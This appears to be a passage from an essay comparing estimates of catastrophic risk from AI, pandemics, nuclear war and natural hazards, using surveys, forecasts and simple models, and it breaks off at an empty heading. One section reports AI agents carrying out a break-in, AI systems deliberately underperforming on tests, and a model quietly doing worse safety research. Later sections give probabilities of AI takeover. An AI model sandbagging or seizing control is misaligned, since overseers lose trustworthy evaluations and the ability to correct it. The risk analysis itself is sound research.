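In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) uses a model with six parameters, from the number of people with the means and the intent to the number who would die. His evidence includes past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. He puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year. He estimates that it might rise to 1.0% if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also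 helped them plan an attack. The difference amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates were similar to his.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probabilities directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how it would change under 13 assumptions about AI and several about safeguards. These were some of the experts' medians:

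| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar, so the wide gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament doesn't appear here. The study's estimate that AI would multiply the risk by five is also fairly close to the factor of about seven in Righetti's model. But the two estimates cover different events, since Righetti counts only lone attackers, and they may share some evidence because he used a forecasting survey.

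The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds in the influenza scenario. They are protection against users who try to trick an AI system into helping, and a law that makes companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also had to assume that governments require the most advanced systems to be proprietary, so that nobody can download one and remove its protections. That is a demanding assumption, since Wisakanto and colleagues noted in 2025 that freely available systems were only slightly behind the proprietary ones. If a dangerous ability reaches the public within months, prevention depends more on the DNA companies' checks.

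Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030. In April 2025, soon after they answered, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it. The institute thought AI had probably met another of the 13 conditions.

The 0.3% is therefore out of date. It averaged over futures in which AI passes the test early and futures in which it doesn't. The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passes early, so they can't have given an early pass more than a 20% chance, even if they saw no risk otherwise (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). As before, this is approximate because it combines medians.

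The simplest correction would be to move straight to 1.5% a year, which, if constant, gives a 14% chance of such an epidemic over ten years, compared with 3% at 0.3% a year. But the experts may have imagined that any AI able to pass the test would also be very capable in other ways. If o3 passed because the test was easier than they thought, the risk should rise by less. An uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without AI, is one way to find out. Carpenter and colleagues mention an early one by the think tank RAND, in which AI made little difference to teams planning an imaginary attack, but that study used the much weaker systems of its day.

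The definition of a global catastrophe requires about 8,000 times as many deaths as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Estimating catastrophic risk therefore requires multiplying the 0.3% or 1.5% by the chance that such an epidemic would grow that large.

### Harms without a baseline

SaferAI's method works best when AI makes an existing crime more common or more damaging. If nobody commits the crime today, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The modeller then has to estimate the number of future attackers directly, without statistics to start from.

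Loss of control is the most important case. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit any of the nine cyber scenarios, because the attackers were AI agents. The number of such attackers depends on how many copies a company runs, and the number of attempts depends on the agents' inclinations. Benchmarks measure ability and provide little evidence about inclination. An AI system might also deliberately do badly on a test, and Murray and colleagues warn that this would make every risk estimate based on its scores too low at the same time. OpenAI has already found GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research, though not on tests of dangerous abilities. The SaferAI team believes its method could be extended to loss of control, since there is still an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm, but it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

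The team makes no such claim for slow social harms, such as job losses across an economy. These harms have no attacker and no single event to count, and AI is only one of their causes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. The maps can help people see where to intervene, but they are qualitative, so anyone who wants an overall probability has to judge the probability of each step, as Carlsmith did.

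An analyst can combine a risk modelled from data with one estimated by judgement, but the total will be about as uncertain as the less certain of the two. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted pathogens between 0.5% and 2%, puts the risk from loss of control between 1% and 20%, and treats the two as independent. The total is between 1.5% and 22%. If years of research then established that the pathogen risk was exactly 1%, the range would narrow only slightly, to between 2% and 21%.

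## How the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters are estimated

Estimates of the risk from natural disasters are much firmer than those for AI. But estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics depend largely on the same kind of expert judgement as those for AI, and some come from the same forecasters.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

There are no past human extinctions to count, and any list of natural hazards might miss one that scientists haven't discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by starting from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years.

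If the natural hazard h is constant, the chance of surviving T years is again (1−h)^T, which for a small h is very close to e^(−hT). If h were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so a hazard that high is very hard to believe. To turn this into a bound, we choose how lucky we are prepared to think our ancestors were. If we allow them luck of 1 in 10, then

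e^(−200,000h) = 0.1, so h = ln(10)/200,000 ≈ 0.0000115,

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A longer record or more generous luck gives a different bound:

| Record of survival | Luck of 1 in 10 | Luck of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (an older fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

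An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.11% over a century, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%. The "1 in 10" is the chance of surviving this long if the hazard were at the bound. This differs from the chance that the hazard is above the bound, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the record.

One objection is that only survivors can study their own past. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that does so will have a long record of survival, even if the risk of extinction is high and nearly all the others died out.

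Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to develop science. They found that the objection is weak when the timing depends substantially on luck. If the hazard were high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, so they would see a short record of survival. In the simplest model, with one lucky step, the correction raises the bound from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

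The objection works only if science takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, since art isn't science. Other species provide a better check, because how long they lasted hardly affects our ability to study their fossils. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years, and even the highest estimate of a typical mammal species' extinction risk is about 1 in 560,000 a year.

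The known natural hazards are also consistent with the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 on the yearly chance of extinction. An asteroid at least 5 km across hits the Earth about once in 6 million years. One estimate is that very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the bound if each one caused extinction, but humans survived an especially severe eruption 74,000 years ago.

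The bound covers only extinction, so it is compatible with a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity every few thousand years. It also covers only hazards that have not grown. Air travel may have made natural diseases more dangerous, but the extinction risk would reach 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had multiplied the natural hazard by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

The same formula allows for a high risk of nuclear attack. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. If we again allow for the possibility that such a long run had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the risk could be as high as 2.8% a year, which would mean a 94% chance of a nuclear attack over a century. There is no such record for AI systems able to take control from humanity.

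### Nuclear war, from the first attack to the aftermath

One nuclear war in the 72 years to 2017 suggests a rate of 1 in 72 a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, explain why this is a poor guide. The United States bombed Japan when no other country could retaliate in kind, tension between states varies from year to year, and several later crises might have ended in war but didn't. An analyst can instead estimate a chain:

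yearly chance of a nuclear attack × chance that it escalates to full-scale war × chance that the war kills more than a chosen number of people × chance that civilisation never recovers.

Baum and colleagues concentrate on how a war starts. A state may knowingly strike first, or it may wrongly believe that it is already under attack and "retaliate". The yearly rate is therefore

(threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false alarms × chance that a false alarm leads to a launch),

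with threats and false alarms counted per year. They divide these two routes into 14 scenarios, including an ordinary war that escalates and a military exercise that looks like an attack. All four inputs rise together in a crisis, so multiplying their long-run averages gives too low an answer, as it does with linked steps in an AI model.

They also list 60 historical incidents but give no probability of war, because they think any figure would involve too much guesswork. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to causing a nuclear war. In 1962, for example, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. According to other accounts, the submarine never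 came close to firing it.

In 2008, Martin Hellman estimated the annual probability that a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis would lead to full-scale nuclear war. He assumed 0.06 events a year that could start such a crisis and a one-third chance that each would. Multiplying these gives 2% a year, or one crisis in about fifty years, so the historical part of his estimate depends on a single case, the Cuban missile crisis itself. The remaining steps have no historical precedent. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation from there to full-scale war. The resulting probability of full-scale nuclear war from this scenario is 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

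Later forecasts fall within that range, but this doesn't confirm it. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. Group figures like this can hide enormous disagreement. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

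The last step, estimating the harm a nuclear war would do, is even less certain. A large war could fill the upper atmosphere with soot, cool the planet and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* (Baum, 2015) says that nobody knows how severe the consequences for humanity would be. Researchers disagree even about how a small nuclear war would affect the climate. Some modellers assume that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, and find a change in climate without precedent in recorded history. The simulations in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed low enough for the weather to remove it fairly quickly, and no run led to a nuclear winter.

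Extinction is even harder to cause. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would do this.

Hellman's range, extended to a century, gives a 2% to 39% chance of full-scale war. The table multiplies this chance by three possible values for the last step, on the assumption that any full-scale war would kill enough people to pass the threshold.

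| Chance that civilisation never recovers from a full-scale war | Risk per century, low | Risk per century, high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

The highest figure is about 2,000 times the lowest. The recovery step accounts for a factor of 100, and no past event directly tests it.

### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. A sample of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

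| Group | Median | Middle half of the answers | Equivalent annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with an AI forecast that uses the higher threshold. The 2022 tournament used the higher threshold for nuclear war, and its 12 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 8% by 2100, or about 0.11% a year.

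The superforecasters' answers are less consistent. In 2022, their median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1.8%. Two years later, a smaller group put the chance of a disaster one-eightieth that size by 2045 at only 1%. The earlier forecast's five extra years explain only part of the difference. The two groups also had different members, and those in the 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts in teams. Still, a difference this large is a reason not to read much into a factor of two between any two medians.

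Experts thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was the most likely of the conflicts they considered. They gave it a 25% chance by 2030 and estimated that it would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. They gave a 5% chance to fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people, and estimated that this would roughly triple the risk. These forecasts are now over two years old. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, but participants already knew that date when they answered.

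Unlike the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, the survey's policy questions asked only about causal effects, and not about what a policy's adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. Two of the six general policies came out clearly ahead:

- A secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25% according to the median expert, and by 15% according to the median superforecaster.
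- "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake and plans how to prevent them, would cut it by 20% or 10%.

The other four policies were a test ban, a treaty to stop making material for nuclear weapons, an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them, and limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems. Experts thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42%.

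The experts' median estimate was that failsafe reviews had a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 30% if a nonprofit had $500 million to spend on the effort. Based on the medians, the money would lower the risk by 0.15 × 20% × 5% = 0.15 percentage points, saving at least 15,000 lives in expectation. The calculation is rough because it combines medians and because the experts came mostly from the United States, western Europe and South Asia. But it shows that even a disputed probability can help a funder compare projects.

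### Why the largest epidemics matter most

Epidemics have happened often enough that researchers can estimate their frequency from past cases. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182. They measured each one's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They excluded epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments ended many of them early.

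Above a fairly low intensity, the data follow a power law:

P(intensity of at least i) ∝ i^(−0.71).

An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only 10^0.71 ≈ 5 times as rare. If epidemics last equally long, each tenfold band of intensity accounts for about twice (10/5) as many expected deaths as the band below it. Across four such bands, the top one contains fewer than 1% of the epidemics but more than half of the expected deaths. If the exponent were above 1, small epidemics would account for more of the expected deaths than large ones. Because it is below 1, only the size of the population limits the average, so an estimate of expected deaths depends mainly on events larger than any in the record.

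Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how often epidemics of a given intensity should occur now. The fourth row below comes from extending their curve by hand.

| Epidemic | Average interval |
|---|---|
| As intense as Covid-19 | 59 years |
| As intense as Covid-19 might have been without lockdowns and other controls | 209 years |
| As intense as the 1918 influenza | 400 years |
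| Kills 10% of humanity in one year | about 3,000 years |

If such an epidemic occurs once every 209 years on average, the chance of at least one in a hundred-year life is 38%. Marani and colleagues think environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would raise this chance to 76%. For an epidemic expected once every 3,000 years, the chance by 2100 is about 2.4%, but this estimate is extrapolated to an intensity 17 times that of the worst epidemic in the data. It also accounts for better medicine only through the recent number of outbreaks.

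In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should occur at least once in 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine takes a year. We can partly check this estimate against humanity's survival record. If every such pandemic had caused extinction, the annual extinction risk would be above even the loosest bound of 1 in 14,000. So either most of these pandemics would leave enough survivors for humanity to recover, or the true curve falls faster than the fitted one, or crowding and travel have made pandemics far worse than they were for most of our history.

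### Engineered pathogens

None of this carries over easily to a designed pathogen. An attacker might want a virus that kills as many people as possible, a trait that natural selection doesn't favour. The risk depends on what laboratories will be able to make, who will want to use it and how well defences will work, and AI may change all three.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie fitted a power law to deaths from biological attacks and warfare, and estimated the chance of existential catastrophe at about 0.00019% a year, or 0.019% a century. Aird (2020) collected this and other estimates in a database. Those for engineered pandemics over roughly a century range from 0.0001% to about 3%, the philosopher Toby Ord's figure. Some are for extinction and others for any existential catastrophe, but that can hardly explain a 30,000-fold difference.

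Splitting the problem into steps doesn't guarantee agreement. Two sets of scientists estimated the chance that experiments on making influenza more transmissible would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020). This should have been one of the easier risks to estimate, because laboratories keep records of accidents.

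### How much of each estimate is data

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. For asteroids, by contrast, researchers could draw on astronomical models. Applying the same distinction to the estimates in this section gives a rough ranking, from the most data to the least:

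| Estimate | Main data | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | 200,000 years of survival, fossils, asteroid counts | Whether modern life has increased any natural hazard |
| Severe natural pandemic | 395 epidemics | How far the curve extends, and how much medicine helps |
| Nuclear catastrophe | One war, 60 incidents | How close the incidents came, and what would follow a war |
| Engineered pandemic | A few attacks, laboratory accidents | What people will be able and willing to make |
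| AI catastrophe | Tests of AI systems, small incidents | Nearly every step |

More data doesn't always make a better estimate. Beard and colleagues rated simple extrapolation from past events "low" for rigour, because people can select and interpret those events in very different ways. They rated surveys of experts "medium", and Bayesian networks, large scientific models and structured methods such as Delphi studies higher.

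Their description of AI research is partly out of date. In 2020 they knew of no Bayesian network for any existential risk and no superforecasters who had estimated the chance of extinction. Researchers have since tried both, and SaferAI has used crime data to model cyberattacks. The methods for estimating AI risk have caught up with those for nuclear war, but the evidence still lags behind.

The amount of data also depends on the severity of the outcome. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that a probability of catastrophe has to take severity into account. Past epidemics provide a good deal of evidence about the chance of another pandemic like that of 1918, much less about one that kills a tenth of humanity, and almost none about one that ends civilisation. The reverse is true for natural hazards as a whole, because humanity's long survival puts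 a limit on estimates of the chance of extinction but not of lesser disasters. An analyst who compares AI with nuclear war at the level of extinction is therefore comparing two judgements, even though nuclear war risk has eighty years of history behind it.

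## Putting AI on the same scale as the other risks

The best-known comparison of AI with other dangers rests on judgements of this kind. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated how likely each of several risks was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
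| Human-caused risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The total agrees with the rule for separate routes, which gives a 17.8% chance (1 in 5.6) of at least one catastrophe if the risks are independent. AI accounts for more than half of that chance, and removing nuclear war would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

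Ord's ranking applies only to existential catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill billions of people without permanently ruining humanity's future. Ord gave it a low probability partly because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could cause extinction.

He wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts AI between about 3% and 30% and engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. AI would still rank above nuclear war, which reaches at most 0.3%.

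*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject. Asteroids, which have some of the best data, support that criticism. Ord put their risk at 1 in a million, but Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level strike at about 1 in 300 million. (Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which may explain some of the gap.)

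*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* suggests treating Ord's figures as a ranking. But a funder dividing $100 million also needs to know whether AI is twice as dangerous as nuclear war or a hundred times as dangerous, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Ord's second look, and a much lower estimate

In a talk in early 2024, Ord revisited four of the risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. When a reader pointed out that scientists now also expected worse damage at a given temperature, he agreed that "mixed" might be a better description.

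He said nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was about to expire (it has since expired), and a foundation that provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. The news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had developed several Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models were making it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen.

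His verdict on AI was mixed as well. Companies were racing each other, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He was also encouraged that language models learn a lot about human values from text, don't have to be agents, and might level off near human ability. The last two points now look weaker, since companies sell agents built on these models and AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

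Ord gave no new probabilities, saying that none had changed much. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, so the risk of nuclear war could have doubled without changing his table.

A critical review of *The Precipice* reached far lower figures for AI and engineered pandemics by splitting each into steps:

| Engineered pandemic causes extinction | Probability | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Probability |
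|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen able to do it is biologically possible | 1% | People develop AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything | 50% |
| Someone could make it within a century | 10% | It becomes able to take over | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | It has a reason to take over | 10% |
| Public health measures fail everywhere | 10% | It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% |
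| Vaccines and treatments come too late | 10% | | |
| Product | 0.0002% | Product | 0.05% |

The product for pandemics is about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure, and the product for AI is 200 times lower. If the product for AI and Ord's figure for nuclear war are both correct, nuclear war is twice as great an existential risk as AI.

The pandemic estimate depends heavily on its first step, which the reviewer puts at 1%. Even if the other four steps were certain, the product would be 1%, less than a third of Ord's figure. The reviewer chose 1% because a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave too few for humanity to recover, while Ebola, perhaps the deadliest disease that spreads readily between people, kills about 90% of those it infects. This is a good argument against extinction, but a much weaker one against a collapse from which civilisation never recovers,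 which Ord also counted.

The AI estimate depends on how the reviewer worded the steps. One reader who disagreed assigned his own probabilities to the same four steps (80%, 5%, 30% and 99%) and got 1.2%. He gave the second step only 5% because he expected many AI systems, none of them strong enough to take over alone. He then replaced the two middle steps with one, that many AI systems seek power and together succeed in taking it, and gave it 10%. His beliefs about AI hadn't changed, but his total rose to 7.9%, close to Ord's 10%.

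### How the ranking depends on the outcome and the group

For every risk, the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the superforecasters' median probabilities of each by 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe, to show roughly how likely they thought each kind of catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

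| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |

Nuclear war ranks as the most likely cause of catastrophe, and AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The two kinds of pathogen also switch order between the two rankings. *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) gives a plausible reason for AI's high extinction figure. People in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and some of them might escape even the worst pandemic, but an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

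The experts ranked the risks differently:

| Group | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction | Pathogen extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% |
| Specialists in each risk | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.55% | 1.01% |

The specialists put AI first on both measures. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and nearly six for AI catastrophe, which is enough to reverse the order of the two risks.

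The specialists' row combines estimates from different groups, so it isn't any one group's ranking. AI experts supplied the AI figures, nuclear experts the nuclear ones, and just seven biology experts the 1.01%. Some fields may also attract more worried people than others. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says every group thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. This conflicts with the specialists' medians, which put pathogens above nuclear weapons.

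Comparing one person's answers about several risks avoids some of this trouble. In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute says that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some people apparently expect more disasters of every kind, and this general pessimism affects the ratio between two of their estimates less than it affects either estimate alone.

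Even the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk varies a good deal. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' extinction figure for AI is five times their nuclear one. The two nuclear estimates are close, at 0.1% and 0.074%, so almost all of the difference comes from the AI estimates. Ord's broader definition probably explains part of it, because it also counts an AI taking permanent control without killing everyone.

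The superforecasters' ranking may also be out of date. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, forecasts of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus rose from 6% to 15%. *The Extinction Tournament* calculates that a similar rise would move the superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%, above their 4% for nuclear war. But when the institute contacted a few of the participants again in May 2023, most hadn't changed their minds.

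The superforecasters didn't think the likeliest catastrophe should always get the most money. When the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, they also divided a hypothetical $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, and gave nuclear war the most. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded rather than as the greater danger.

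### AI's share of the total

The 2026 expert panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI and from any cause, using the tournament's 10% threshold. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of each panellist's total risk. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

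Here are those shares beside rough ones calculated from the older estimates:

| Estimate | Outcome | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 24% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 60% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 60% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | Catastrophe | 30% |
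| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Catastrophe | 67% |

AI's share of the total risk can mislead because it depends on which other risks are counted. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%. AI makes up 38% of the 1% and 81% of the 0.47%. Either they reserved about half of the risk for causes that the tournament didn't name, or the gap arises because medians of separate questions needn't sum to the median for the total. Ord did reserve a good part of his total for unnamed causes, putting unforeseen risks at 1 in 30.

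The 2026 panellists also disagreed about what to count as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share saw the other dangers as substantial even without AI. Two panellists could therefore expect the same disasters but report different shares, if only one of them counted an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe.

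### Yearly rates with different thresholds

Converting two estimates to annual hazards puts them on the same timescale, but it does nothing about a difference in outcome. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe over the 78 years to 2100, which is equivalent to

1 − 0.88^(1/78) ≈ 0.16% a year.

The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, or 0.24% a year. Nuclear war therefore looks about one and a half times as likely as an AI catastrophe in any given year.

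But the 2024 survey counted any nuclear disaster that killed more than 10 million people, while the AI figure covers only catastrophes that kill about 800 million or more. The nuclear experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used the higher threshold and put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8% by 2100, which is only about 0.11% a year. By that estimate, an AI catastrophe is one and a half times as likely as a nuclear one.

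No standard factor converts one threshold to the other. The two nuclear forecasts suggest that a disaster 80 times as deadly is only about 2.3 times as rare, though they came from different experts. The power law for past epidemics implies that it would be about 22 times as rare (80^0.71), if both disasters last equally long. Applying these factors to AI would put the annual chance of an AI disaster with at least 10 million deaths at 0.37% or 3.7%, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

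Financial thresholds can mislead even more. In the Delphi study, 18 kinds of AI risk each had an estimated probability of more than 10% within five years, or over 2% a year. That is more than eight times the 2024 hazard for nuclear war. But, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, $100 billion in losses was enough to count, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that.

### Counting an overlapping disaster once

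Some of the tournament's teams named biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could kill most people. If an AI started a nuclear war that killed a billion people, those deaths could count towards both the AI question and the nuclear one. Adding the two forecasts would then count the same deaths twice.

The same disaster can also go uncounted. The tournament had separate questions about biological attacks by states and by "non-state actors", defined as people or organisations. Williams points out that a pathogen released by an AI might fit neither category. The experts gave higher overall risks from pathogens than the superforecasters did, but fairly similar estimates for attacks and laboratory leaks, so they may have had such cases in mind.

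Ord's table has a similar gap. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he doesn't specify whether his estimate for "unaligned" AI covers people misusing AI that does what they want, or AI making nuclear war more likely by upsetting the balance between rival states. If it leaves these out, the total risk from AI should be higher than his 1 in 10.

An analyst can avoid both errors with a fixed rule:

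1. If an AI system causes the disaster by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, count the disaster under AI, whatever weapon the system uses.
2. Otherwise, count it under the weapon or other cause, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Give disasters that people cause with AI itself, such as swarms of autonomous drones, a row of their own.
3. If one disaster leads to another, count only the first.
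4. Within each row, separate the risk that would exist without AI from the risk that AI adds.

Under this rule, a virus released by an AI that has escaped human control counts as an AI catastrophe. If a cult makes the virus with a chatbot's help, it counts as an engineered pandemic. If a general launches missiles because an AI warning system mistook a flock of birds for an attack, that counts as nuclear war.

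The fourth step doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular attack would have happened without AI. The analyst estimates the risk with and without AI and takes the difference, as Righetti did for lone attackers with pathogens. Here is an invented example for the period to 2100, in which each figure is the chance that the first catastrophe is of that kind:

| First catastrophe | Risk without AI | Risk added by AI | Total |
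|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting against people's wishes | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Other causes | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| All | 5% | 7% | 12% |

The total risk is 12%. An analyst who added 7% for AI to the full figures for pandemics, nuclear war and other causes would get 15%, because she would count three percentage points twice. If she instead added 4% for AI to older estimates of the other risks that didn't account for AI, she would get 9%, because she would leave those three points out.

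AI's share is 33% if it includes only the first row and 58% if it includes everything AI adds, so anyone publishing a share should specify which they mean. Someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines and disease surveillance needs the whole 3% for engineered pandemics, while someone deciding how strictly to regulate AI needs the 7% for everything AI adds. Pandemic spending and AI regulation may prevent some of the same deaths, so their benefits can't simply be added together.

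### Could AI make the other risks smaller?

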